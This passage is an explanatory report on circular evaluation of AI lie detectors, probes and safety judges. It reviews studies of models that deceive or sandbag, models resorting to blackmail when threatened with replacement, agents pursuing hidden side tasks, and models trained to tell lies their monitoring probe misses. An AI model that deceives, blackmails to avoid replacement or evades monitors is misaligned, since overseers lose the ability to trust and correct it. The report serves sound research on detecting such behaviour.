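Searching for misbehaviour is legitimate when the aim is to show that a failure can occur. If a company says its model will never blackmail anyone, one genuine transcript of it doing so refutes the claim, however many scenarios the researchers tried. Järviniemi and colleagues accept this use as red-teaming. They distinguish it from making claims about the nature of misalignment, such as why a model misbehaved. The same search can undermine those claims.

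In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, models under threat of replacement resorted to blackmail. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the study openly lists the changes its researchers made to elicit misbehaviour. Those changes don't weaken the evidence that the blackmail happened, but the reported rates apply only to the tuned scenarios. Lynch and colleagues also removed threats and goal conflicts to study their effects, and regression to the mean could exaggerate the differences they measured. The propensity study found effects in the same direction using random settings, which strengthens the causal claim. However, three of its 11 environments are adapted from the earlier study, so they may have inherited some of its tuning.

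A genuine transcript can support a narrower claim than it first appears to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers then picked out impressive combinations of signs without asking how often they would arise by chance. For example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which looked like evidence that she could combine words. When Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Washoe did make those signs, and a model can really write a blackmail message, but showing that either reflects an intention requires control conditions that rule out simpler explanations.

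A collection of known failures is also a poor guide to how often users will encounter them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. One used prompts from real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a representative sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by at least half, the prompts from past failures predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, and the representative sample did so 92% of the time. The comparison covered at most nine types of prohibited content over three releases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

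Regression to the mean may partly explain the poor forecasts. Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them tend to make a new model look better, even if the new model fails just as often on other prompts. Forecasts from representative samples can still be badly wrong for other reasons. Williams and colleagues predicted that a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service.

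Representative samples are also inefficient for finding very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues therefore still recommend stress tests for such risks. They also suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias. If 0.1% of real conversations are of a risky type, and a model misbehaves in 4% of a random sample of that type, the type contributes 4 cases per 100,000 conversations. Researchers can't make the same correction for a scenario they have revised by hand until the model misbehaves, because nobody knows what share of real use it represents.

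## Labels and judges that share evidence with the detector

A test can be circular even when its transcripts, scenarios and models are all new, if the labels that mark which transcripts contain lies are based on evidence the detector also reads. The labels and the detector then tend to share the same mistakes, and the test counts those mistakes as successes. Suppose a model's written reasoning reveals 60% of its lies, and a judge that reads the reasoning catches 80% of those but only 10% of the others. The judge catches 52% of the lies overall. If the team can't confirm the lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal and so excludes them, the judge's measured catch rate rises to 80%.

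### Four detectors and 13 model organisms

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. They compared four detectors:

- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply but not the system prompt
- the Apollo probe, their version of the deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reads activations across the reply
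- the did-you-lie probe, which reads activations while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no"

They first prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge may have followed this trend partly because it could read some models' reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which answer without written reasoning, and at least 0.74 on every other model.

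Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One kind answers as though the user were a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. To make each organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, recorded the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 edit them for consistency, and trained the model on the edited responses without the prompt.

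Besides reading the organisms' reasoning, the researchers checked whether the hidden beliefs affected other tasks. For example, they asked for French translations whose grammar depends on the user's gender. The gender organisms acted on their trained belief in 60% of these translations for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

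The table compares the medians of the three detectors other than the judge. The prompted lies come from the models the researchers turned into organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

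The Apollo probe is almost useless on the organisms when judged by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC matches that of the did-you-lie probe. It still ranked many lies above honest answers, and much of its failure came from a threshold suited to everyday instructions rather than to these questions.

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had discarded lies that the reasoning didn't reveal. It may also have had an advantage because it is closely related to GPT-5.5, which edited the text that the organisms learned to reason from, but the study doesn't measure this. Discarding those lies may even have helped the probes a little, because activations during a reply carry information from the reasoning before it. The probes could therefore score even lower on lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

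To find out why the probes did worse on organisms, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, and the researchers attribute its lower score on the trained organisms to the training. But the prompted model also had the instruction to deny in its context while it answered. The probe may have done worse on the organisms because that written cue was missing.

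### Verifying a belief is itself lie detection

To show that a model organism is lying, its builders must show that it believes the opposite of what it says. Any method that can show this is already a lie detector that works in at least one setting. Cooney and colleagues conclude that a test can include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect. The test could never include a model that hid its belief in every setting, although that kind of model matters most.

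Beliefs that one method can reveal may also be easier for other methods to detect, though this is an open question. If they are, testing on verified organisms overstates every detector's performance. A team could test for this by checking beliefs with several methods, then comparing how well detectors do on lies where only one method confirmed the belief and on lies where all of them did.

Smith and colleagues describe a more damaging version of the problem, in which a team labels a transcript honest whenever the reasoning contains no sign of deception. If a detector caught a lie that the reasoning didn't reveal, the team would count the correct detection as a false alarm.

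Skipping verification is no better. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found that the builders of three had checked only the behaviour. One team wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Asking a model about itself is also unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the most common base for such organisms, falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

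Comparing a model's answers across settings can mislabel uncertain answers as lies. One public dataset labels an answer a lie if the model answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly under neutral wordings but wrongly when the user states a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and that model disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. An error in the key doesn't by itself make a label wrong, because a lie depends on what the model believes. But the gap suggests that many of the supposed lies came from questions on which the model was unsure and changed its answer.

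One way to avoid this problem is to claim less. A team that wants a detector to help catch harmful actions can label transcripts by what the model did, without judging what it believed. Cooney and colleagues call this aim the weak hope for lie detectors and think it remains plausible. The strong hope is to show, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a particular goal, which requires evidence about its beliefs.

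Another way to avoid this problem is to establish what a model believes from something the detector can't read, such as the record of how the model was trained. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI did this in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, mostly of statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so the label can be determined from the text alone. They then tested the probes on two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so a judge that reads only the text should do no better than chance. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.995.

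Any consistent difference between two models' activations could separate them, even one unrelated to lying. Such a difference would be as likely to give an AUROC near 0 as near 1, so success on a single pair of models could be chance. That explanation is less likely here because Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold on other data, and it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. An irrelevant difference would seldom separate the two groups so well at that threshold. They also report that their probes work well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes failed, so the earlier probes' low scores may be due more to the detectors than to any limit on what can be detected from activations.

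Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model holds a belief if it could not have done well in training without absorbing it. Smith and colleagues warn that such training implants only some beliefs, and that checking which ones the model absorbed brings back the original difficulty. Even so, errors in labels taken from a training record have no obvious connection to what a probe measures. They should usually lower a good probe's score, so bad labels can't easily explain a score of 0.995.

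Some models also say false things without having been built for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used Qwen models, whose Chinese developer trains them to avoid or misstate facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. Using them removes the worry that a model built for a test is unusually easy to detect, but a correct answer on one occasion doesn't prove that the model believed it on another.

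Casademunt and colleagues took their reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini and used the same model's honesty score as the ceiling for comparison. They rightly call this score an upper bound, since it comes from grading a model on its own answers.

### Labels written into the input

A detector can also pick up the label from the text that produced the behaviour, such as the honest and deceptive instructions that Natarajan and colleagues used. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 paper, measured how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on such text. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, cut the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also trained organisms that never mention the behaviour. On these, probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text. These scores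 may overstate the loss, since a model that has learned to underperform by reflex may have no internal signal for a probe to find.

Filtering may also leave part of the leak, because activations on later tokens still carry information from the prompt. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* acknowledges that this gives a probe an advantage over a judge that can't see the instruction to sandbag.

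The same imbalance affects Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of probes with judges. Their agents do a task for a user, and some also have instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The probes had an AUROC of 0.987 for detecting steps towards the side task, compared with 0.977 for the best judge that saw only the agent's actions. The probes read activations influenced by the system prompt, which the judges couldn't see.

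The researchers included a useful control, because they counted an instructed agent's steps as harmless until it began the side task. Suppose a probe detected only the instruction. It would rank harmful steps above every step by an honest agent, but would do no better than chance against these early steps. If the early steps make up a share q of the harmless examples, its AUROC would be

1 − q/2

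This reaches 0.987 only if q is below 3%. Given the control, the instruction is therefore unlikely to explain the whole score unless early steps were very rare. However, a small leak could still account for a lead of 0.01.

Deleting the text that reveals monitoring can't by itself show whether a probe tracks that text or the model's belief that it is being monitored. In one audit, a probe for this belief had an AUROC of 1.00. It fell to 0.50 when the auditor removed a single tag from the prompt, but barely changed when a random stretch of text of the same length was removed instead. The auditor concluded that the probe tracked the prompt's wording and not the model's beliefs. But the tag was also how the model could tell that it was being monitored, so without it even a perfect reader of the model's beliefs would score 0.50. A better test would convey the same fact in different words, or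 keep the tag and tell the model that it means nothing. The auditor did have separate evidence against the probe, since removing the probe's direction from the activations didn't stop the behaviour.

Leaked text can lower a score as well as raise it. Devbunova had a language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions, and some of the rewrites accidentally included answers. Her usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as testing before she removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterward. The leaked answers had made the probe seem less reliant on layout than it was.

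### Judges and red-team classifiers

Language models now supply many of the labels used to test other detectors, so a judge's errors can affect every score that depends on it. Suppose a team uses sample transcripts to revise its judge's instructions, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. The team tries ten versions on 100 transcripts, and each version truly agrees with people 90% of the time. If the versions make independent errors, the best will appear to agree about 94% of the time.

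The remedy is to label a second set of transcripts and not use it until the instructions are final. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), a study outside AI safety, shows how little extra work this takes. Its researchers labelled 540 items to tune a judge's prompt and another 108 to check the result, and they hid the judge's initial scores from themselves while labelling.

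A high agreement rate can also be empty. If 95% of transcripts are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For this judge, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, so κ is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason. It also finds that safety judges are less reliable on subjective criteria and subtle harms.

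Better instructions may not fix a judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 safety judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their defaults. A team that writes its own definition of harm may still get labels that reflect the judge's default one.

Red-team classifiers face a harder version of the problem when the same classifier both picks out a model's most harmful-looking outputs and decides whether they are harmful. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and the team draws N independent outputs per request, the chance of at least one false success is

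1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at 1% and N at 100, this is 63%, even for a model that never produces anything harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect with 6,642 human labels of outputs from four open models. In one comparison, the red-team method with the highest reported success rate fell to last place after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. That method relied on drawing many outputs and selecting among them with a judge.

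The study's best-known claim, that safety judges do little better than a coin flip on such outputs, needs more caution because people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. By the study's counts, they agreed with StrongREJECT on 1,437 and disagreed on 5,205. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample of these outputs, half harmful and half harmless. A copy of StrongREJECT would flag everything in that sample and score exactly 50%, however well it did on ordinary outputs. Judges that share many of its errors would also score near 50%, so the result probably understates how well the four judges do on all the outputs of a red-team exercise. The result does show that they offer little protection against StrongREJECT's false alarms.

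The same study proposes a more reliable benchmark of the 41 requests, out of 100, on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy rises from 57% on all the requests to 70% on these 41, but the researchers seem to have used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the gain. With about 27 balanced labels per request, picking the top 41 would add roughly 5 to 9 points by chance even if all the requests were equally hard to judge.

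To keep one classifier from both selecting and scoring, HarmBench (2024) provides one for developing red-team methods and another for the final test. A method that exploits the first classifier's quirks therefore gains nothing from them in the test unless the second shares them. Classifiers often do share quirks, though. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge's accuracy was as low as 17% on outputs that the other three judges had all got wrong. Evaluations therefore still need a sample of human labels, which should include outputs that no classifier flagged.

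### Published answers as ground truth

Labels from published research are independent of a detector only if the detector hasn't learned them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments to work out what individual components of a language model do. They chose six tasks for which researchers had published explanations, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts.

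When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, the agent, about one of the six tasks without letting it run any experiments, it listed the components involved and the published role of each. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the published work, so the agent, the judge and the answer key all drew on the same source. Reading Claude's output would not have revealed this, because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly used its own terms, and still made mistakes. On another task, it could guess an explanation close to the published one.

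To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, the researchers mixed the real results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. The stable accuracy before the drop could reflect either memory or an ability to draw correct conclusions from noisy results.

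Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One component was labeled as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that described the component correctly would have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers score each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it puts such interchangeable components together. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. Memory of a paper can still help an agent find a good grouping, but the score now depends on the model's behaviour rather than on agreement with the paper.

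They suggest using the measure to pick the best of several runs, but the measure would become circular again if a team then reported the winning run's score. On a task about acronyms, the agent's best run scored 0.30, higher than the experts' grouping at 0.16, but the agent's average was −0.02.

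## Reusing one test across many rounds of development

Teams rarely test a detector just once. They test a version, look at its score, change something and test again on the same transcripts. Each score reveals a little about the test labels, even if nobody on the team reads the transcripts, and the team uses that information in the next version. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because earlier results on the data affect what people test on it next.

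The error that reusing a test can cause depends on whether the team chose its detectors in advance, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If a team fixes k detectors before seeing any scores and tests them all on the same n examples, the largest error in their measured accuracies is of the order of √(log k / n). If each detector can depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can produce an error of the order of √(k / n). Going from 10 detectors to 1,000 multiplies the error by about 1.7 when the team fixes them beforehand, and by 10 in the worst adaptive case.

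*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a strategy that reaches this worst case on leaderboards, the public rankings in machine learning competitions. Suppose a test has 200 transcripts. An attacker submits 100 lists of random guesses about which transcripts contain lies, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each transcript. The attacker keeps about 50 lists, which agree with the true labels about 53% of the time on average, and their majority vote agrees about 65% of the time. If the attacker submits 400 lists, the vote reaches about 78%, while the best single list would score about 60%. On new transcripts, the vote would be right half the time.

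A team that tries 100 small changes to a judge's instructions and keeps every change that raised the score can improve its score by luck, much as it could by submitting random guesses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a similar procedure in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout (test) examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same holdout set. The classifier scored over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each feature on held-out data, which looks like good practice, meant that the holdout set was no longer independent of the classifier. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the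 checks and the final score would still have used the same data.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which developers can query only through a program. They have full access to a separate training set. For each new detector, the program takes these steps:

1. It computes the detector's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between the averages with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise.
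3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score, so the developers learn only that this score roughly holds up.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score plus fresh noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a published answer. If no transcript has much influence on the answers, developers can't use those answers to fit a detector to particular transcripts. With enough data, every answer given before the budget runs out is very likely to be close to the truth, however developers choose their detectors. On the random data, the program prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the features carried a weak real signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

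The guarantee requires a great deal of data. Let m be the number of queries, B the budget, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For modest budgets, the constants in the proof require a holdout set of about

1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

examples. For 100 queries, a budget of 10, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 55 million. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and their own experiment worked with 10,000 examples and less noise. A team with 200 transcripts could still run the program, but the proof would tell it nothing about the accuracy of the answers.

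A probe can score perfectly on its training data, so the gap between training and holdout scores would exceed the threshold on almost every query and quickly exhaust the budget. A team can avoid this by giving the program scores from a separate validation set instead, because the guarantee holds for any source of initial estimates.

A small test can support a simpler scheme that reveals only whether a detector passed. Dwork and colleagues also analyse such yes-or-no questions, and the simplest case is a team that stops at the first pass. Every answer before then is "no", so the team could have listed in advance the detectors it would try. Suppose the pass mark is an AUROC of 0.90 on 100 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of 20 such detectors passes is at most about 1.4%.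 The team can report that its detector passed, but it doesn't get an unbiased estimate of the detector's AUROC.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. With n test examples, the error in the team's published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the team chooses its k submissions. This bound grows very slowly with k, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √k. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if the team fixes its submissions in advance.

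For 100 submissions and 10,000 examples, their formula gives 95% confidence that the published accuracy is within about 0.15 of the true accuracy. With 200 examples, the margin grows to 0.57, which is larger than the gap between chance and perfect accuracy.

The Ladder does better in practice than this bound suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old best. They attacked it with random submissions on 4,000 labels, and its error stayed within the range expected from chance, while an ordinary leaderboard's score became badly biased. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on the website Kaggle, and the Ladder's ranking was very close to the original.

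The drawback is that developers learn nothing about small improvements. If an old judge and a new one differ in whether they are right on 20 of 200 transcripts, the new one's score appears only if it gets at least five more transcripts right than the old one. The protection also weakens if one team uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several groups within a company that share their results would create the same problem.

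### Evidence from large benchmarks

Studies of heavily used benchmarks have found much less overfitting than the worst case allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original methods as closely as they could to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

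Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.69 points. The ranking of models hardly changed. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old photographs, newer models should have gained little on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues think that the new photographs were slightly harder. They asked people to pick out the photographs that matched each category. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test when the new photographs were the ones people selected most often, but about 12 points lower when people had selected the new photographs about as often as the original ones. This supports distribution shift as the main cause of the drop, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

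Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test because most of them randomly split one test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition, while private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting to the public part. Among the top submissions, the two scores sometimes differed by more than chance would explain, but usually by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

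The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies in arguing that overfitting from reuse turned out not to be the main problem. The evidence from automated searches over training settings is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of searches, further searching had led to settings that do worse on fresh data than earlier ones.

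### Whether safety tests have the same protection

One reason for the good results is that the models make similar errors. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Similar errors reduce selection inflation, which probably also helps safety teams that compare closely related probes. It helps less when they compare a probe with a judge, because the two can make quite different errors.

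Another explanation is that researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder, by building only on clear improvements. Safety teams may do this as well, but many also read the transcripts that their detector got wrong, and they learn far more from these than from a score. ImageNet researchers could inspect their errors too, but writing special rules for a few of 50,000 images would have barely changed their accuracy. When a safety team tests on 100 transcripts, a new line in the judge's instructions that corrects 5 of them raises accuracy by five points.

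A test is also harder to overfit through reuse when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, but tests of lie detectors usually have only two, so they lack this protection.

The largest difference is the size of the tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts typical machine learning test sets at 10,000 examples or more. With 10,000 examples, the vote of 400 random lists would score only about 54%, compared with 78% on 200 transcripts. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and several of the competitions where they found large gaps had only a few hundred.

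A large test set can also come from only a few sources. One of the competitions with a large gap had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but Roelofs and colleagues found that they came from only seven people and that the organisers had not split them at random. Thousands of transcripts from 13 model organisms would have a similar weakness as evidence about new models. TrojAI found no sign of overfitting from repeated submissions, but its test set held 288 models, far more than 13.

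The ImageNet result is also less reassuring for safety because it concerns the ranking of models. People choosing the best image classifier could still trust the ranking after every score fell by 11 points or more, but anyone relying on a lie detector needs to know how many lies it catches. A drop of that size would matter to them whether it came from reuse or from harder cases.

### Training or choosing a model with its own detector

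Circularity can also arise when a developer uses a detector to train or choose a model and then uses the same detector to show that the model is honest. Suppose a company has two candidate models and a detector that never raises false alarms. One model lies in 4% of its replies, and the detector catches three quarters of those lies, so it flags 3% of replies. The other lies in 10%, but the detector catches only a fifth of those lies, so it flags 2%. If the company releases the model with fewer flags, it releases the one that lies more. Testing more transcripts won't expose this mistake, because the detector will still flag about 2% of that model's replies.

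A flag rate in a system card, a developer's published report on a model, is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know whether the developer used the detector to train or choose that model. Cundy and Gleave (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that some developers already use monitors in training, and they expect the use of lie detectors to grow.

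Cundy and Gleave, who work at FAR.AI, tested what happens when a lie detector helps to label training data. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant knows certain facts and can answer a user's question truthfully or deceptively. A probe checks each answer, and expensive reviewers, who prefer the truth, see only the answers it flags. Cheap reviewers, who tend to prefer lies, judge the rest. The study simulated both kinds of reviewer by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability that a reviewer prefers the truthful answer is

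exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie only 12% of the time. A model trained on these preferences does best by telling lies that the probe misses.

Whether models learned this strategy depended on the detector and the training method. Under reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own answers and learns which earn high rewards, more than 85% of answers were deceptive when the probe caught fewer than about 75% of lies. Models that learned only from existing pairs of answers had deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because they had less opportunity to discover which lies escaped detection. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model also reduced lying.

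In one run, the probe caught 57% of lies during labelling, and the trained model then lied in 93% of its answers to 100 test prompts. Almost all the answers scored below the threshold used in training, so a developer relying on that probe and threshold would have concluded that the model was honest. A judge based on GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, identified the lies. Many of the lies still scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms.

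Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in a follow-up from FAR.AI, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They applied the method to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When they set the probe to catch 99% of the lies in the labelling data, undetected deception after training made up 34% of answers from the smallest model and 14% from the largest.

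An answer counts as undetected deception if GPT-4o labels it deceptive and the probe doesn't flag it. The same probe therefore helps train and score the model. This is less of a problem than it would be if the score were the share of answers the probe flags, because a lie the probe misses counts against the model. The probe read the original model's activations, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also retrained it on the activations of the trained models. The results changed no more than they did between repeated training runs.

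The score still depends on GPT-4o, whose labels matched human ones 91% of the time in the earlier study, so the exact value of 14% is uncertain. The improvement with size is weak evidence that larger models are worse at fooling their detectors, because Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute part of it to the larger models' lower rate of lying before reinforcement learning began.

In one of their examples, an assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. She asks how the protest plans are going, and the assistant gives a misleading answer that leaves out the leak. The probe scored that answer 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it scored an honest answer from another training run 0.0043. Any threshold low enough to flag the lie would also have flagged the honest answer.

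Cundy and Gleave recommend checking the trained model with monitors that had no role in labelling. Good ones may be hard to find, because a monitor trained on different data can raise too many false alarms. With thresholds set to catch 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues' usual probes flagged 0.3% of honest answers for Llama models and 1.9% for Qwen models. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A second probe trained on the original data would avoid those false alarms, but it might miss the same lies as the first.

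A developer could instead train a model to make its lies easier to detect. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, an online account of a small experiment, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenter trained a probe on role-played lies, then fine-tuned the model on the same examples to improve the probe's score, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs too much. The probe did better on role-play examples that neither training step had used. It did worse on two other sets of lies, on which it had previously done well or fairly well.

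The held-out examples did not reveal the damage because they came from the same dataset. Fine-tuning may have linked the probe to a quirk of the role-play data or to a kind of lying that is rare elsewhere. The experimenter considered the quirk the most likely explanation. Adjusting fewer of the model's parameters restored some of the lost transfer, but not all. The experiment covered only one small model, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown.

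A reader of the account suggested repeating the fine-tuning with a probe that points in a random direction. If the model could learn to make even that probe score well on held-out role-play, a high score after fine-tuning would show only that the model had adapted to the probe.

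## How common circular analysis is in AI safety evaluation

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many papers on probes, judges or red-team classifiers involve circular tuning, so any percentage for the field would be a guess. Individual studies can show how circular analysis arises and how much it distorts a score, but not how common it is.

Researchers who know the problem have offered only impressions of how common it is, and the nearest counts come from neighbouring fields. Järviniemi and colleagues believe that researchers studying misalignment commonly revise a scenario until a model misbehaves, but they cite only one example. Méloux and colleagues write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that reports of artefacts "abound" in probing and related methods. They are referring to results that also appear in untrained networks, which is a different problem from choosing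 probes on their test data.

### Data leakage in science

Data leakage occurs when a model's training or tuning uses information the model would not have in real use, often about the test data. It includes circular selection, but also simpler errors such as having no separate test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews in 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

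Only 20 of the 41 reviews have a figure for how many papers the reviewers examined. Together, these 20 found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share in each review ranges from 15% in a review of neuroimaging to 100% in two small reviews. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560 papers, and without it the combined share is 48%.

Even 48% is a poor estimate for science as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan list only reviews that found errors, which inflates the percentage. The total of 648 is too low, because nobody has checked most papers. According to AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, it is probably "a vast underestimate".

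The error closest to circular tuning is selecting features using the whole dataset, including the test portion. In two of the reviews with known totals, this is the only error listed, and it affected 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology and 23 of 41 in genomics. Trained researchers can therefore make this mistake more often than not. These figures don't give a rate for safety detectors, because Kapoor and Narayanan leave out research on machine learning methods and engineering applications, where most detector papers belong. Researchers in those areas may know the rules better, but they may also try many more settings.

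### Detectors in computer security

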